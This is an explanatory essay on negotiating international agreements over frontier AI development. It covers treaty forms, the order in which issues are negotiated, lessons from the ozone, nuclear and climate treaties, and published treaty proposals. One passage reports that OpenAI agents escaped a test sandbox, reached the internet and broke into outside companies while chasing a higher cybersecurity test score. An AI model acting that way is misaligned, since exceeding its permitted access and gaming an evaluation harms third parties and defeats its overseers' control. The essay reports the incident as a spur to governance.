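# International agreements on frontier AI development: what to negotiate first, how much to cover, and what earlier treaties teach

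## What is being negotiated, and what has been agreed so far?

International agreements on frontier AI development are commitments between states about how companies and governments may build the most capable AI systems. As of December 2026, no binding treaty limits how these systems are built. States have produced weaker measures: declarations from several summits, a human-rights treaty that has been slow to take effect, two United Nations bodies that study and discuss AI, and a promise by the United States and China to keep talking.

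### Frontier AI, and why states might want an agreement

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, along with the work of building them. One year's frontier system is ordinary a year or two later. To build one, a company uses a very large number of specialised chips in data centres to train a model, a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that engineers wrote. Engineers then train the model further on particular tasks, test it and decide whether to release it. AI systems now do a growing part of that engineering.

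Strictly, "superintelligence" means AI far more capable than humans at most tasks, but since September 2026 the US government has also used the term for advanced AI in general. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that month to adopt it, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). An official text on "super intelligence" may therefore concern systems already on sale.

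One reason to want an international agreement is that AI companies can operate beyond the reach of any one country's rules. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), a review essay on global AI governance, points out that companies tend to look for more permissive jurisdictions. Another reason is competition between states. Two countries might both be safer if both slowed down, yet each may do better by racing, whatever the other does. If the rival slows, racing wins the lead, and if the rival races, slowing gives the lead away. So both race and end up worse off than if they had slowed together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to AI companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). How well the term fits depends on how dangerous the race is, because a government that expected racing to end in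 disaster for everyone might prefer to slow down even alone.

An autonomous system could also accidentally set off a cyberattack or disrupt critical infrastructure in another country, a risk that VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes as common to Washington and Beijing. Most states build no frontier systems, and they may care less about limits than about access to the technology and capacity-building, meaning help with the skills and infrastructure needed to use and govern it.

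States also have reasons to hold back. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. The United States does not want to give up its lead, while China does not want an agreement that would keep it behind. Another difficulty is that private companies, not states, build most frontier AI. Chesterman stresses that a few companies decide what to build, how fast, and with what safeguards, so governments would have to agree with one another and then make their own companies comply.

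### Sequencing, scope and subsidiary issues

Sequencing is the order in which negotiators take up issues and in which obligations take effect. The two orders can differ, since negotiators might discuss inspections last but have them start first. Sometimes one step cannot work without another, as with the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA that both governments would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents before they could settle how serious an incident must be for one government to notify the other.

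An agreement's scope is the set of activities, actors, systems and states it covers. A treaty might apply only to training runs that use more than a specified amount of computation, known as a compute threshold. Another might apply to every use of AI by public authorities, or only to weapons. Two treaties on artificial intelligence can therefore have almost no subject matter in common.

A subsidiary issue is one that negotiators handle after another issue, under it, or as a means to it. AI safety would be subsidiary in a trade negotiation if, for example, one side offered an AI hotline to win lower tariffs. It can be hard to tell whether an issue is subsidiary. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the September understanding on AI was part of an eight-point consensus that also included a $30 billion tariff arrangement, but this does not show that one depended on the other.

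### The forms an agreement can take

The rules on treaties come mostly from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. A "memorandum" or a "charter" may or may not be a treaty, depending on whether the states meant to take on legal obligations.

A political declaration is the least binding form of agreement. Governments announce shared aims, and a government that later ignores them damages its reputation but breaks no law. The AI summits have produced declarations of this kind.

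A bilateral understanding is an agreement between two governments. Its legal weight depends on its form, which can range from a signed treaty to separate accounts that each side publishes of what the leaders said. The US-China understanding of September 2026 is closer to the latter, and the two accounts differ slightly. The US refers to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's foreign ministry, in a reply quoted by Mint, said that it respects the American wording without adopting it.

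A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets general aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. A state that joins the convention can usually stay out of a protocol. Governments took this approach to protecting the ozone layer. The 1985 convention committed them to research and cooperation but not to specific cuts, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol then limited the production of ozone-depleting chemicals. Chesterman calls the protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history.

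A full treaty sets out specific duties in its first text. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, for example, contained both the ban and a four-year deadline for each party to destroy its stockpile. States know what they are accepting when they join, but the specific duties also make joining harder.

### How a treaty becomes binding

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a good example of the stages because it has stalled partway through them. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its members spent two years drafting the text with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, and the Council adopted it in May 2024, as TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reported. Adoption fixes a treaty's wording but does not bind anyone to it.

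The convention then opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Signing expresses support and creates a modest duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention. A signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join.

Ratification is a state's final consent to be bound by a treaty, usually given after approval at home. That approval can be hard to get, as under the US Constitution, which requires the support of two-thirds of the senators present. The EU ratified the AI convention on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

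When the convention enters into force, it will bind only those that have ratified it. Its text requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In September 2026 the EU was still the only party to have ratified, according to Portfolio's Hungarian analysis *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Since the EU is not a member of the Council, the convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them by members.

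Portfolio draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is legally binding in form but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments gain some reputation by signing and do not yet have to change much at home. Part of the delay is procedural, since parliaments and ministries take time. Portfolio suggests there is also a political motive, because entry into force would start regular meetings of the parties, which would interpret the text and monitor how states apply it.

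The conditions that drafters set for a treaty's entry into force can give particular states power over whether it takes effect. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States declined to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, and it did not enter into force until 2005. An AI treaty that required ratification by the countries with most of the world's advanced chips would give those countries similar leverage. Without such a condition, the treaty could enter into force among states that build no frontier AI.

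### What exists in December 2026

The AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Chesterman notes that by the Paris meeting of 2025, the organisers had replaced "AI Safety" in the title with "AI Action". The two UN bodies originate in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text that UN members adopted in September 2024. A General Assembly resolution set them up in August 2025. One is a panel of 40 scientists and other experts, and the other is a recurring meeting of governments.

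Most recently, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said on 20 November 2026 that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found no public explanation from either government of how anyone would monitor this.

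A day after Trump's announcement, states meeting in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons extended their talks on a possible autonomous weapons accord by two years. They did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 of the convention's 128 parties wanted a binding treaty, but the forum decides by consensus and the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

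| Instrument or forum | Date | Members | Binding? | Limits AI development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Bletchley Park 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026 | States that the host invites; signatories vary | No | No |
| Council of Europe framework convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024 | 21 signatories in June 2026; one ratification by September 2026 | Yes in form, but not in force in September 2026 | No; it protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
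| UN scientific panel on AI | Created August 2025 | 40 experts | No | No; it assesses evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Created August 2025; meetings set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027 | Open to all UN members | No | No |
| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreed September 2026; next talks set for November | United States, China | No known legal obligation | No |
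| US-China "joint guardrails" and human role in military decisions | November 2026 | United States, China | No known legal obligation | Unknown; no details of the guardrails |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Mandate renewed 21 November 2026, to run until 2028 | 128 states | No; legal form of any accord still open | No; the subject is weapons |

Coverage is both thin and uneven. In 2024 a UN advisory body checked which states had joined the seven most important international AI initiatives outside the UN. According to Chesterman, who worked on the body's report, only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all of them, and at least a hundred states belonged to none.

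### Why demand rose in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a closed test environment and reached the internet. They broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios reports that the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has long advocated fast development, said afterwards, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

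A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reprints most of the text. The signatories argue that if AI systems that do AI research speed up progress enough, capabilities may outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and society may need to buy time. They add that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing everyone together do not exist. They therefore asked the US government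 to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter asks for the ability to slow down, and people who disagree about whether to use that ability could both sign it. It contains no proposed limit and no treaty text. Its 1,324 signatories volunteered, so their views don't show what most employees think. The letter matters because senior people inside the competing companies said publicly that competition keeps any one of them from slowing down alone.

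The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws also urged the companies to coordinate, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September. They said joint pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. World leaders at the UN General Assembly that month called for pacing, coordination and capacity-building. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but wanted practical solutions to follow.

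Chesterman argues from history that large changes in international institutions need a crisis, as the United Nations needed the Second World War. It is doubtful that the July break-in was large enough, but the tone in Washington did change after it. Until that change, Trump had argued that regulation would help China win the race. By late November, the new tone had led to an announcement without terms.

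Negotiators trying to turn such announcements into a treaty would have to decide what to negotiate first, and whether an early, easy agreement would make a harder one more likely or only delay it. They would also have to judge whether the published treaty proposals offer a workable order, and how many activities and states an agreement must cover to be worth having. It also matters whether governments, both at the UN and between Washington and Beijing, are treating safety as a goal in itself or placing it behind trade, access and growth. International law may already oblige states to prevent some of the harm, even without a treaty. When states tried to govern the deep seabed, the Moon, outer space and Antarctica, they disputed who would share the gains, who could stay outside the agreement and who would check compliance. A further question is how far those disputes would return in a negotiation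 over AI.

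## Does it matter which issue is negotiated first?

The order of issues can determine whether states reach an agreement at all, mainly because one side may have to give something up before it gets anything back. If it doubts that the other side will deliver, it may refuse the first step even though both would gain from completing the exchange. Order also affects bargaining power, because a state that has already secured what it wanted most can wait on everything else while its partner is still in a hurry.

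Negotiators have four main ways to order their work. They can start with the easiest issue, start with the most urgent one, agree on a framework and add protocols later, or settle everything together in a package deal. Negotiations often combine these approaches. For example, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed an easier treaty on testing but was itself a package deal.

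### The easiest issue first

Governments that distrust each other can begin with a small commitment, such as exchanging information, and see whether the other side keeps its word. If it does, a larger one looks less risky. Bodansky and Diringer (2010) argue in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* that states usually come to trust an institution slowly, by watching it work. One of their examples is the European Court of Human Rights. At first, states could join the European Convention on Human Rights without accepting the court's jurisdiction, and by 1970 the court had delivered only nine judgments. Governments accepted its jurisdiction one by one as they got used to it, and by 2010 it was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year.

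An easy first step can also produce knowledge. In 1979 European and North American governments disagreed about how serious acid rain was, so they signed an air pollution convention that provided for monitoring and research but required no emission cuts. According to Bodansky and Diringer, the research helped convince governments that they needed to act, and they later agreed to protocols on particular pollutants. An agreement to share reports of AI incidents might serve the same purpose among governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is.

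Starting with an easy agreement risks removing the pressure for a harder one. Leaders get credit for signing, the public stops worrying, and the difficult issue drops off the agenda. Keeping an easy promise is also weak evidence of good faith. A hotline, for example, demands so little of two governments that neither learns much about whether the other would halt a profitable training run.

### The most urgent issue first

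Strict measures are easier to pass while people are alarmed. In *International Environmental Negotiations*, a review of three books on the subject, Parson (1997) reports the views of two contributors. According to Szell, supporters of strict controls in the ozone talks pushed hardest when political concern was high, and the measures they won stayed in place after the concern faded. Zartman holds that states with conflicting interests typically need a dramatic moment, perhaps a crisis, before they will settle. If the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents was such a moment for AI, negotiators have limited time to use it.

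But the most urgent issue is often the hardest, and if talks on it fail, the chance to agree on anything may be lost. This happened with the atomic bomb. In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were running. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the weapons first and set up controls afterward. Both governments said they wanted to abolish the bomb, but each wanted the other to take the first risk. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

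The urgency of an issue can also be unclear. Parson describes Mortimore's study of failed cooperation in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. If a risk is grave but uncertain, negotiators cannot tell when they must act, so any deadline looks arbitrary and does little to force a deal. Negotiators on AI would have the same difficulty, since nobody knows how capable a system must be before it is too dangerous to build.

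### A framework first, then protocols

States can join a framework convention early, and membership can then make inaction uncomfortable. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, explains that members have to attend regular meetings, where they face new scientific findings and pressure from other governments and domestic groups to do more. The 1992 climate convention, for instance, requires governments to compile inventories of their greenhouse gas emissions and draw up national plans. The convention also settles who will take part in later talks and what they will cover, so negotiators don't have to begin each round by disputing those questions.

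Some frameworks never gain effective protocols or other strong later measures. Gehring describes two nature protection conventions, for the Americas in 1940 and for Africa in 1968, as examples of what lawyers call "sleeping treaties". Neither set up its own institutions to develop the rules. In Parson's review, a contributor named Lang draws a similar lesson from the Bonn Convention on migratory species, where vague duties and weak institutions together made stagnation almost certain.

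Lawrence Susskind, a specialist in environmental negotiation, has criticised the approach for years. In *Strengthening the Global Environmental Treaty System* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2008), he complains that governments often spend a decade or more agreeing that a problem exists and urging one another to act before they begin to discuss timetables. In an earlier book, which Parson reviews, Susskind warns that principles written into the first convention may prove misguided but still constrain later negotiations.

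Drafters can reduce the risk that a framework convention is never followed by specific duties. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*, points out that international law has no fixed model for such conventions, so the first text can be as strong as states will accept. According to Gehring, the 1976 Barcelona Convention on pollution in the Mediterranean required states ratifying the general text to accept more specific duties in protocols at the same time. An AI framework convention could include the same condition, although some states might then decline to join.

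Zartman doubts that weak first agreements will keep leading to strong ones. Earlier environmental agreements did "fall forward", in his phrase, into tighter ones, but he expects this to become rarer because, as the science improves, governments see earlier what they would lose from an agreement, and opponents organise before the first text is finished. On this view, a framework works best while states are still unsure who will lose. The governments with the most advanced AI companies already have a fair idea of what they would lose from limits, which weakens the argument this view could otherwise offer for starting early on AI.

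### Everything in one package

In a package deal, nothing is agreed until every issue is agreed. This allows issue linkage, in which a state accepts a loss on one issue in exchange for a gain on another. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, describes the effect using the "zone of possible agreement", the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Adding an issue can create, enlarge, shrink, or eliminate this zone.

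For example, suppose a leading state and a following state are negotiating two issues, safety limits on frontier AI and shared access to the technology. The leader gains from the limits because they make a dangerous race less likely, while the follower loses a little because they might keep it from catching up. Shared access costs the leader part of its advantage and helps the follower a great deal. The numbers below are made up, and zero means no agreement.

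| Agreement | Leading state | Following state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limits alone | +3 | -1 | The follower vetoes it |
| Shared access alone | -2 | +4 | The leader vetoes it |
| Both together | +1 | +3 | Both accept |

If the two states discuss the issues separately, they agree on nothing. If they link them, both come out ahead.

Now suppose that they negotiate safety first, and the leader promises to share access later. The follower loses 1 for certain and gains 4 if the leader keeps the promise. If *p* is the probability that it does, the follower's expected result is 4*p* - 1, which is positive only when *p* is above 25 per cent. Once the limits are in place, the leader has gained 3, and sharing access would reduce that to 1, so it does better by breaking the promise. A follower that can work this out will put *p* close to zero and refuse, unless something makes breaking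 the promise worse for the leader than keeping it.

The problem remains if the leader shares access first. The leader then loses 2 for certain and gains 3 only if the follower later accepts the limits, so it has to think acceptance is more than about 67 per cent likely. The follower would already have +4 and could keep it by refusing the limits, since accepting them would leave it with +3. Negotiating safety first therefore requires less trust from the state that moves first, but gives the other state more to gain by cheating.

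One answer is to make the two parts take effect together. Another is to divide them into small steps. If the states exchange a tenth of the limits for a tenth of the access, ten times over, the follower never has more than 0.1 at risk. The leader could save 0.2 by withholding one instalment of access, but if the follower then stopped cooperating, the leader would lose 0.1 for each remaining exchange. The leader therefore loses more than it saves by cheating as long as more than two exchanges remain. The arrangement is weakest at the end, because if both states know which exchange is the last, the leader has a reason to cheat there, and the follower, expecting this, has a reason to stop sooner. An agreement with no fixed end date avoids this problem, provided each side can see whether the other has delivered.

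Linking issues can also change domestic politics. *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis, 2001) studies Japanese and European negotiations over farm trade and argues that linkage brings more domestic groups into the lobbying. A car exporter has little reason to care about a rice tariff unless its own access to foreign markets depends on the same deal. Similarly, a chip manufacturer might lobby for an AI safety agreement if the package also reopened a foreign market to its products.

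Direct evidence that linkage produces agreements is scarce. Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, looked for it by comparing successful and failed negotiations over military alliances. Between 1860 and 1945, states were more likely to conclude an alliance when the talks included an offer of trade cooperation, and their commitments were more credible. Between 1815 and 1859, when he thinks states would have put little value on such an offer, the effect on agreement was negative, though Poast warns that he had few cases from those years. States may also have offered trade mainly where they already expected to succeed, which would make linkage look more effective than it was. Still, the difference between the two periods fits the invented example, since a state is unlikely to give something up in return for a concession it does not value.

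A large package can fail because of a single issue. Suppose that a negotiation covers five issues and that each has an 80 per cent chance of being settled, independently of the others. The chance of settling all five is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. Negotiators who kept the issues separate would settle four of the five on average, while those who insisted on a package would have a two-in-three chance of ending with nothing. The package's chances are better than this if a concession on one issue makes another easier to settle, as linkage is meant to do. But the improvement has to be large, because each issue would need about a 96 per cent chance of being settled to give the whole package the 80 per cent chance that a single issue had at the start.

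Adding a single issue can also cause a party to reject a package it would otherwise have accepted. In the invented example, suppose the follower adds a demand to end export controls on chips, which is worth -2 to the leader and +1 to the follower. The package is now worth -1 to the leader and +4 to the follower, so the leader vetoes all of it.

World Trade Organization members opened the Doha Round of trade talks in 2001 as a package. In July 2008, their ministers found common ground on 18 of 20 topics, but the meeting collapsed over the 19th, a rule on when poorer countries could raise farm tariffs in response to a surge of imports. Five years later, members took customs procedures out of the package and reached a separate agreement on them.

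Gehring argues that negotiating issues as a package is useful when states want different things and can exchange concessions, as in trade. With many environmental problems, all states have to take much the same measures and get much the same benefit, so adding issues mostly makes the talks more complicated. He cites the law of the sea negotiations as a warning of how slow and risky an oversized package can be. Frontier AI has both kinds of problem. States that build these systems and states that want access to them have different things to offer each other, as in the example. Two rivals with nearly equal AI industries would ask each other for the same restraint, and they might do better to negotiate it by itself.

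### Ozone: a framework that led to strict limits

The ozone treaties are the best case for starting small. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required no cuts because governments could not yet agree to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-depleting chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. DeSombre stresses that negotiators began without knowing how much damage there was or what preventing it would cost. Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

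Negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, a year before the Vienna Convention entered into force. The protocol first required a cut of 50 per cent by 1999, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *Climate Change Negotiations* (2010). Gehring notes that only 25 states and the European Community signed immediately, but these included most of the major polluters. The parties then amended the protocol in 1990, 1992, 1997 and 1999 to speed up the cuts and cover more chemicals.

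The framework helped, but the protocol's own design also mattered a great deal. It restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so those countries risked losing suppliers and customers. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the next climate change treaty*, credits the protocol's success to credible sanctions, well-designed enforcement and a clear goal. The parties could also tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without asking every government to ratify again. Developing countries had extra time to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for it.

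Opponents of controls were also in a poor bargaining position. According to Szell, supporters could open with extreme demands, retreat from them and still win tighter limits. Opponents could only defend existing practice, and doing so loudly in public was politically damaging. Meanwhile, the manufacturers had begun to develop substitutes for CFCs and could expect to sell them. Like the CFC industry, frontier AI has few major producers, but a company ordered to stop building more capable systems has no obvious substitute to sell.

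### Nuclear weapons: an easy treaty, then a package

In 1958 the nuclear powers began talks on ending all nuclear tests, but inspections were the obstacle. Other countries could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but they could mistake an underground explosion for an earthquake. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering up to three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. That summer the two governments and Britain set underground testing aside and completed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water after less than two weeks of talks in Moscow.

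The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, the main reason for public concern about nuclear testing, but it did not end testing. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, now underground. Negotiators did not finish a ban on all tests until 1996, and that ban is still not in force. It is hard to know whether the partial treaty caused the delay, since the dispute over inspections might have blocked a full ban anyway, but it did remove the strongest public argument for pursuing one.

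The test ban did come before a larger success, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It had shown that the United States and the Soviet Union could negotiate an arms agreement, and they had a standing disarmament committee in Geneva where they could work on the next. China's first bomb test, in October 1964, also gave them a new reason to negotiate, since neither wanted many more states to follow. The Soviet Union particularly feared a West German bomb, and talks moved faster after the United States dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet. These motives would probably have led to negotiations even without the test ban, so it seems to have helped the later treaty rather than caused it.

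The Non-Proliferation Treaty linked several issues. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their nuclear materials. In return, they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise, in Article VI, that all parties would pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. The timing resembles the invented example. From the start, states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them, while the nuclear powers promised disarmament talks with no deadline.

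The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the states without nuclear weapons one later chance to apply pressure, because its parties had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely and, in the same set of decisions, called for a complete test ban by the following year. The test ban treaty was finished in 1996 but has not entered into force, and by then the states without weapons could no longer threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty expire. An AI treaty that asked states behind the frontier to accept limits in return for later access could leave them in the same position, unless their obligations lapsed if the access was not provided.

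### Climate: a framework with weaker results

Governments tried to repeat the ozone sequence with climate change. The 1992 framework convention gave developed countries only a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. Three years later its parties decided to negotiate binding targets, and Bodansky and Diringer say they were following the ozone model. They adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the United States never ratified it, and Barrett says it achieved strikingly little. The Montreal Protocol, which was meant to protect the ozone layer, did more than Kyoto to reduce greenhouse gases because CFCs also warm the climate.

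Climate negotiators took on a much larger task from the start than the ozone negotiators, who began with a few chemicals. Kyoto's targets applied to a group of greenhouse gases and to every part of the economy. The first climate convention had also divided the world into developed and developing countries. States could move between the groups as they grew richer, but in practice the division became rigid. By the 2000s, some developed countries would not accept new targets unless the United States and the large emerging economies also took on commitments. This resembles Susskind's worry that early principles can constrain later ones.

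Bodansky and Diringer suggest that governments moved to binding targets too fast, before they had learned to trust the arrangements or one another. On that view, negotiators should have spent longer on reporting and voluntary pledges. Barrett puts more weight on enforcement, which implies that more time would not have helped without a penalty for staying outside or failing to comply. The ozone case gives some support to Barrett, since its parties went from a framework to binding cuts in only two years. But those cuts were also far cheaper, so the comparison cannot show which explanation is right.

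After Kyoto, governments went back to weaker commitments. The Copenhagen summit of 2009 produced a non-binding accord, under which more than 80 countries made pledges. The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted more than 190 parties but does not bind them to meet their own targets, as Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* explains. The agreement has not kept all its members either. The latest US withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*.

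## What do the published proposals put first, and how do they provide for later steps?

Researchers, campaigners and company executives have published detailed proposals for an AI agreement, and they disagree mainly about when limits on development should begin. Some would ban the largest training runs on the day a treaty takes effect. Others would start with audits, shared principles or cooperation among allies, and add limits later, if at all.

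Most of the proposals measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a trillion trillion of these steps. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times as much.

### Limits from the first day

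*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft of the strict kind. States would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already on sale. Parties would have to report large concentrations of chips, but the draft leaves enforcement for later, and they only promise to negotiate about an agency to check the reports. That agency could lower the thresholds as training methods improved, or lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

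The Soviet Union wanted much the same order for the atomic bomb in 1946, and a government that distrusts its rival would have the same reason to refuse it now. Miotti's treaty would also take effect 60 days after any two states ratified it, so it could be in force without binding any state that builds frontier AI.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence, published a fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It makes verification part of the first agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The coalition would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require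 approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models, even those above the new limit, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The coalition would also locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run used 40 per cent of that, 16 of them would take roughly 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold secretly but would find it hard to cross the upper one.

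Better training methods would undermine both thresholds, so the draft restricts research too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. In just over four years at that rate, a system that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take 10^22, and developers could build it without monitoring. Governments would look for forbidden research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

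These proposals put limits first because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train the next one, which requires more intrusive inspections. Delay also lets chips spread and gives governments time to build secret data centres.

The MIRI draft postpones superintelligence, possibly for decades. Before lifting the limits, governments might want to see years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. They might also require strong controls on misuse, an internationally monitored development project, and a consensus that the alignment methods would work on superintelligence. These are suggestions, and Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open.

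### Audits that can stop a training run

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty. A developer that crossed the treaty's compute threshold would face audits instead of an automatic ban. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and examine models at intervals during development. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make sure development paused. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management.

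Scholefield and colleagues do not give a number for the threshold. They leave it to the institutes and to further research, along with better safety tests and chips that can report how people use them. In the other proposals they review, the suggested starting points for regulation range from 10^21 FLOP (Miotti) to 10^25 FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI), a ten-thousandfold difference.

Governments could take some of the proposed steps before any treaty. Security audits already exist in other dangerous industries, and governments could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Scholefield and colleagues also want compulsory incident reporting, because they suspect that the public and politicians will support a treaty only after seeing concrete harm. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents gives this view some support, since it changed the tone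 in Washington more than earlier warnings had.

The power to pause depends on tests that are not yet good enough for that purpose. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. An honest institute might therefore never approve a frontier model if developers have to prove safety, but might approve nearly all of them if the institute has to prove danger. The proposal leans toward requiring proof of safety, since the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable. A government would then have to enforce that rule against its own leading companies, on the advice of its own institute.

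### A framework first

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* in 2024. According to Scholefield and colleagues, it aims to share the benefits of AI, address its global risks, and make legitimate and effective decisions about how to govern it. The proposal lists nine possible protocols for achieving these aims.

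Under CIGI's plan, only an international joint laboratory could develop systems above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop systems above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed. The plan describes these levels in words rather than in FLOP, so negotiators would still have to agree on which training runs they covered. That is probably the hardest part of the negotiation, and two governments could sign the convention while disagreeing completely on this point.

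*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines the trade-offs of a framework convention on AI. According to a summary by Scholefield and colleagues, Villalobos and Maas worry that separate treaties on separate AI issues would fragment international law. A framework convention could coordinate safety, research, technical standards and benefit sharing. It could also set precise duties where governments agree and the science is clear, and vaguer ones elsewhere.

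Because the convention is so broad, it may commit nobody to very much. Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend that the first text list the intended protocols, with a timetable for negotiating each one. They would also set up an institution from the start, specify how it would verify compliance, and offer market access and a share of the benefits to attract members. Governments can negotiate on schedule and still agree on nothing, so a timetable is weaker than the rule in the 1976 Barcelona Convention, which required states to accept specific duties when they ratified the general text.

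Other researchers would start with non-binding agreements rather than any treaty. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Klein and Patrick expect near-term progress to come from declarations and such agreements among different groups of states. On that view, governments should strengthen the existing collection of summits, standards bodies and safety institutes, and doing so might later make a treaty possible.

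### Allies first, or companies first

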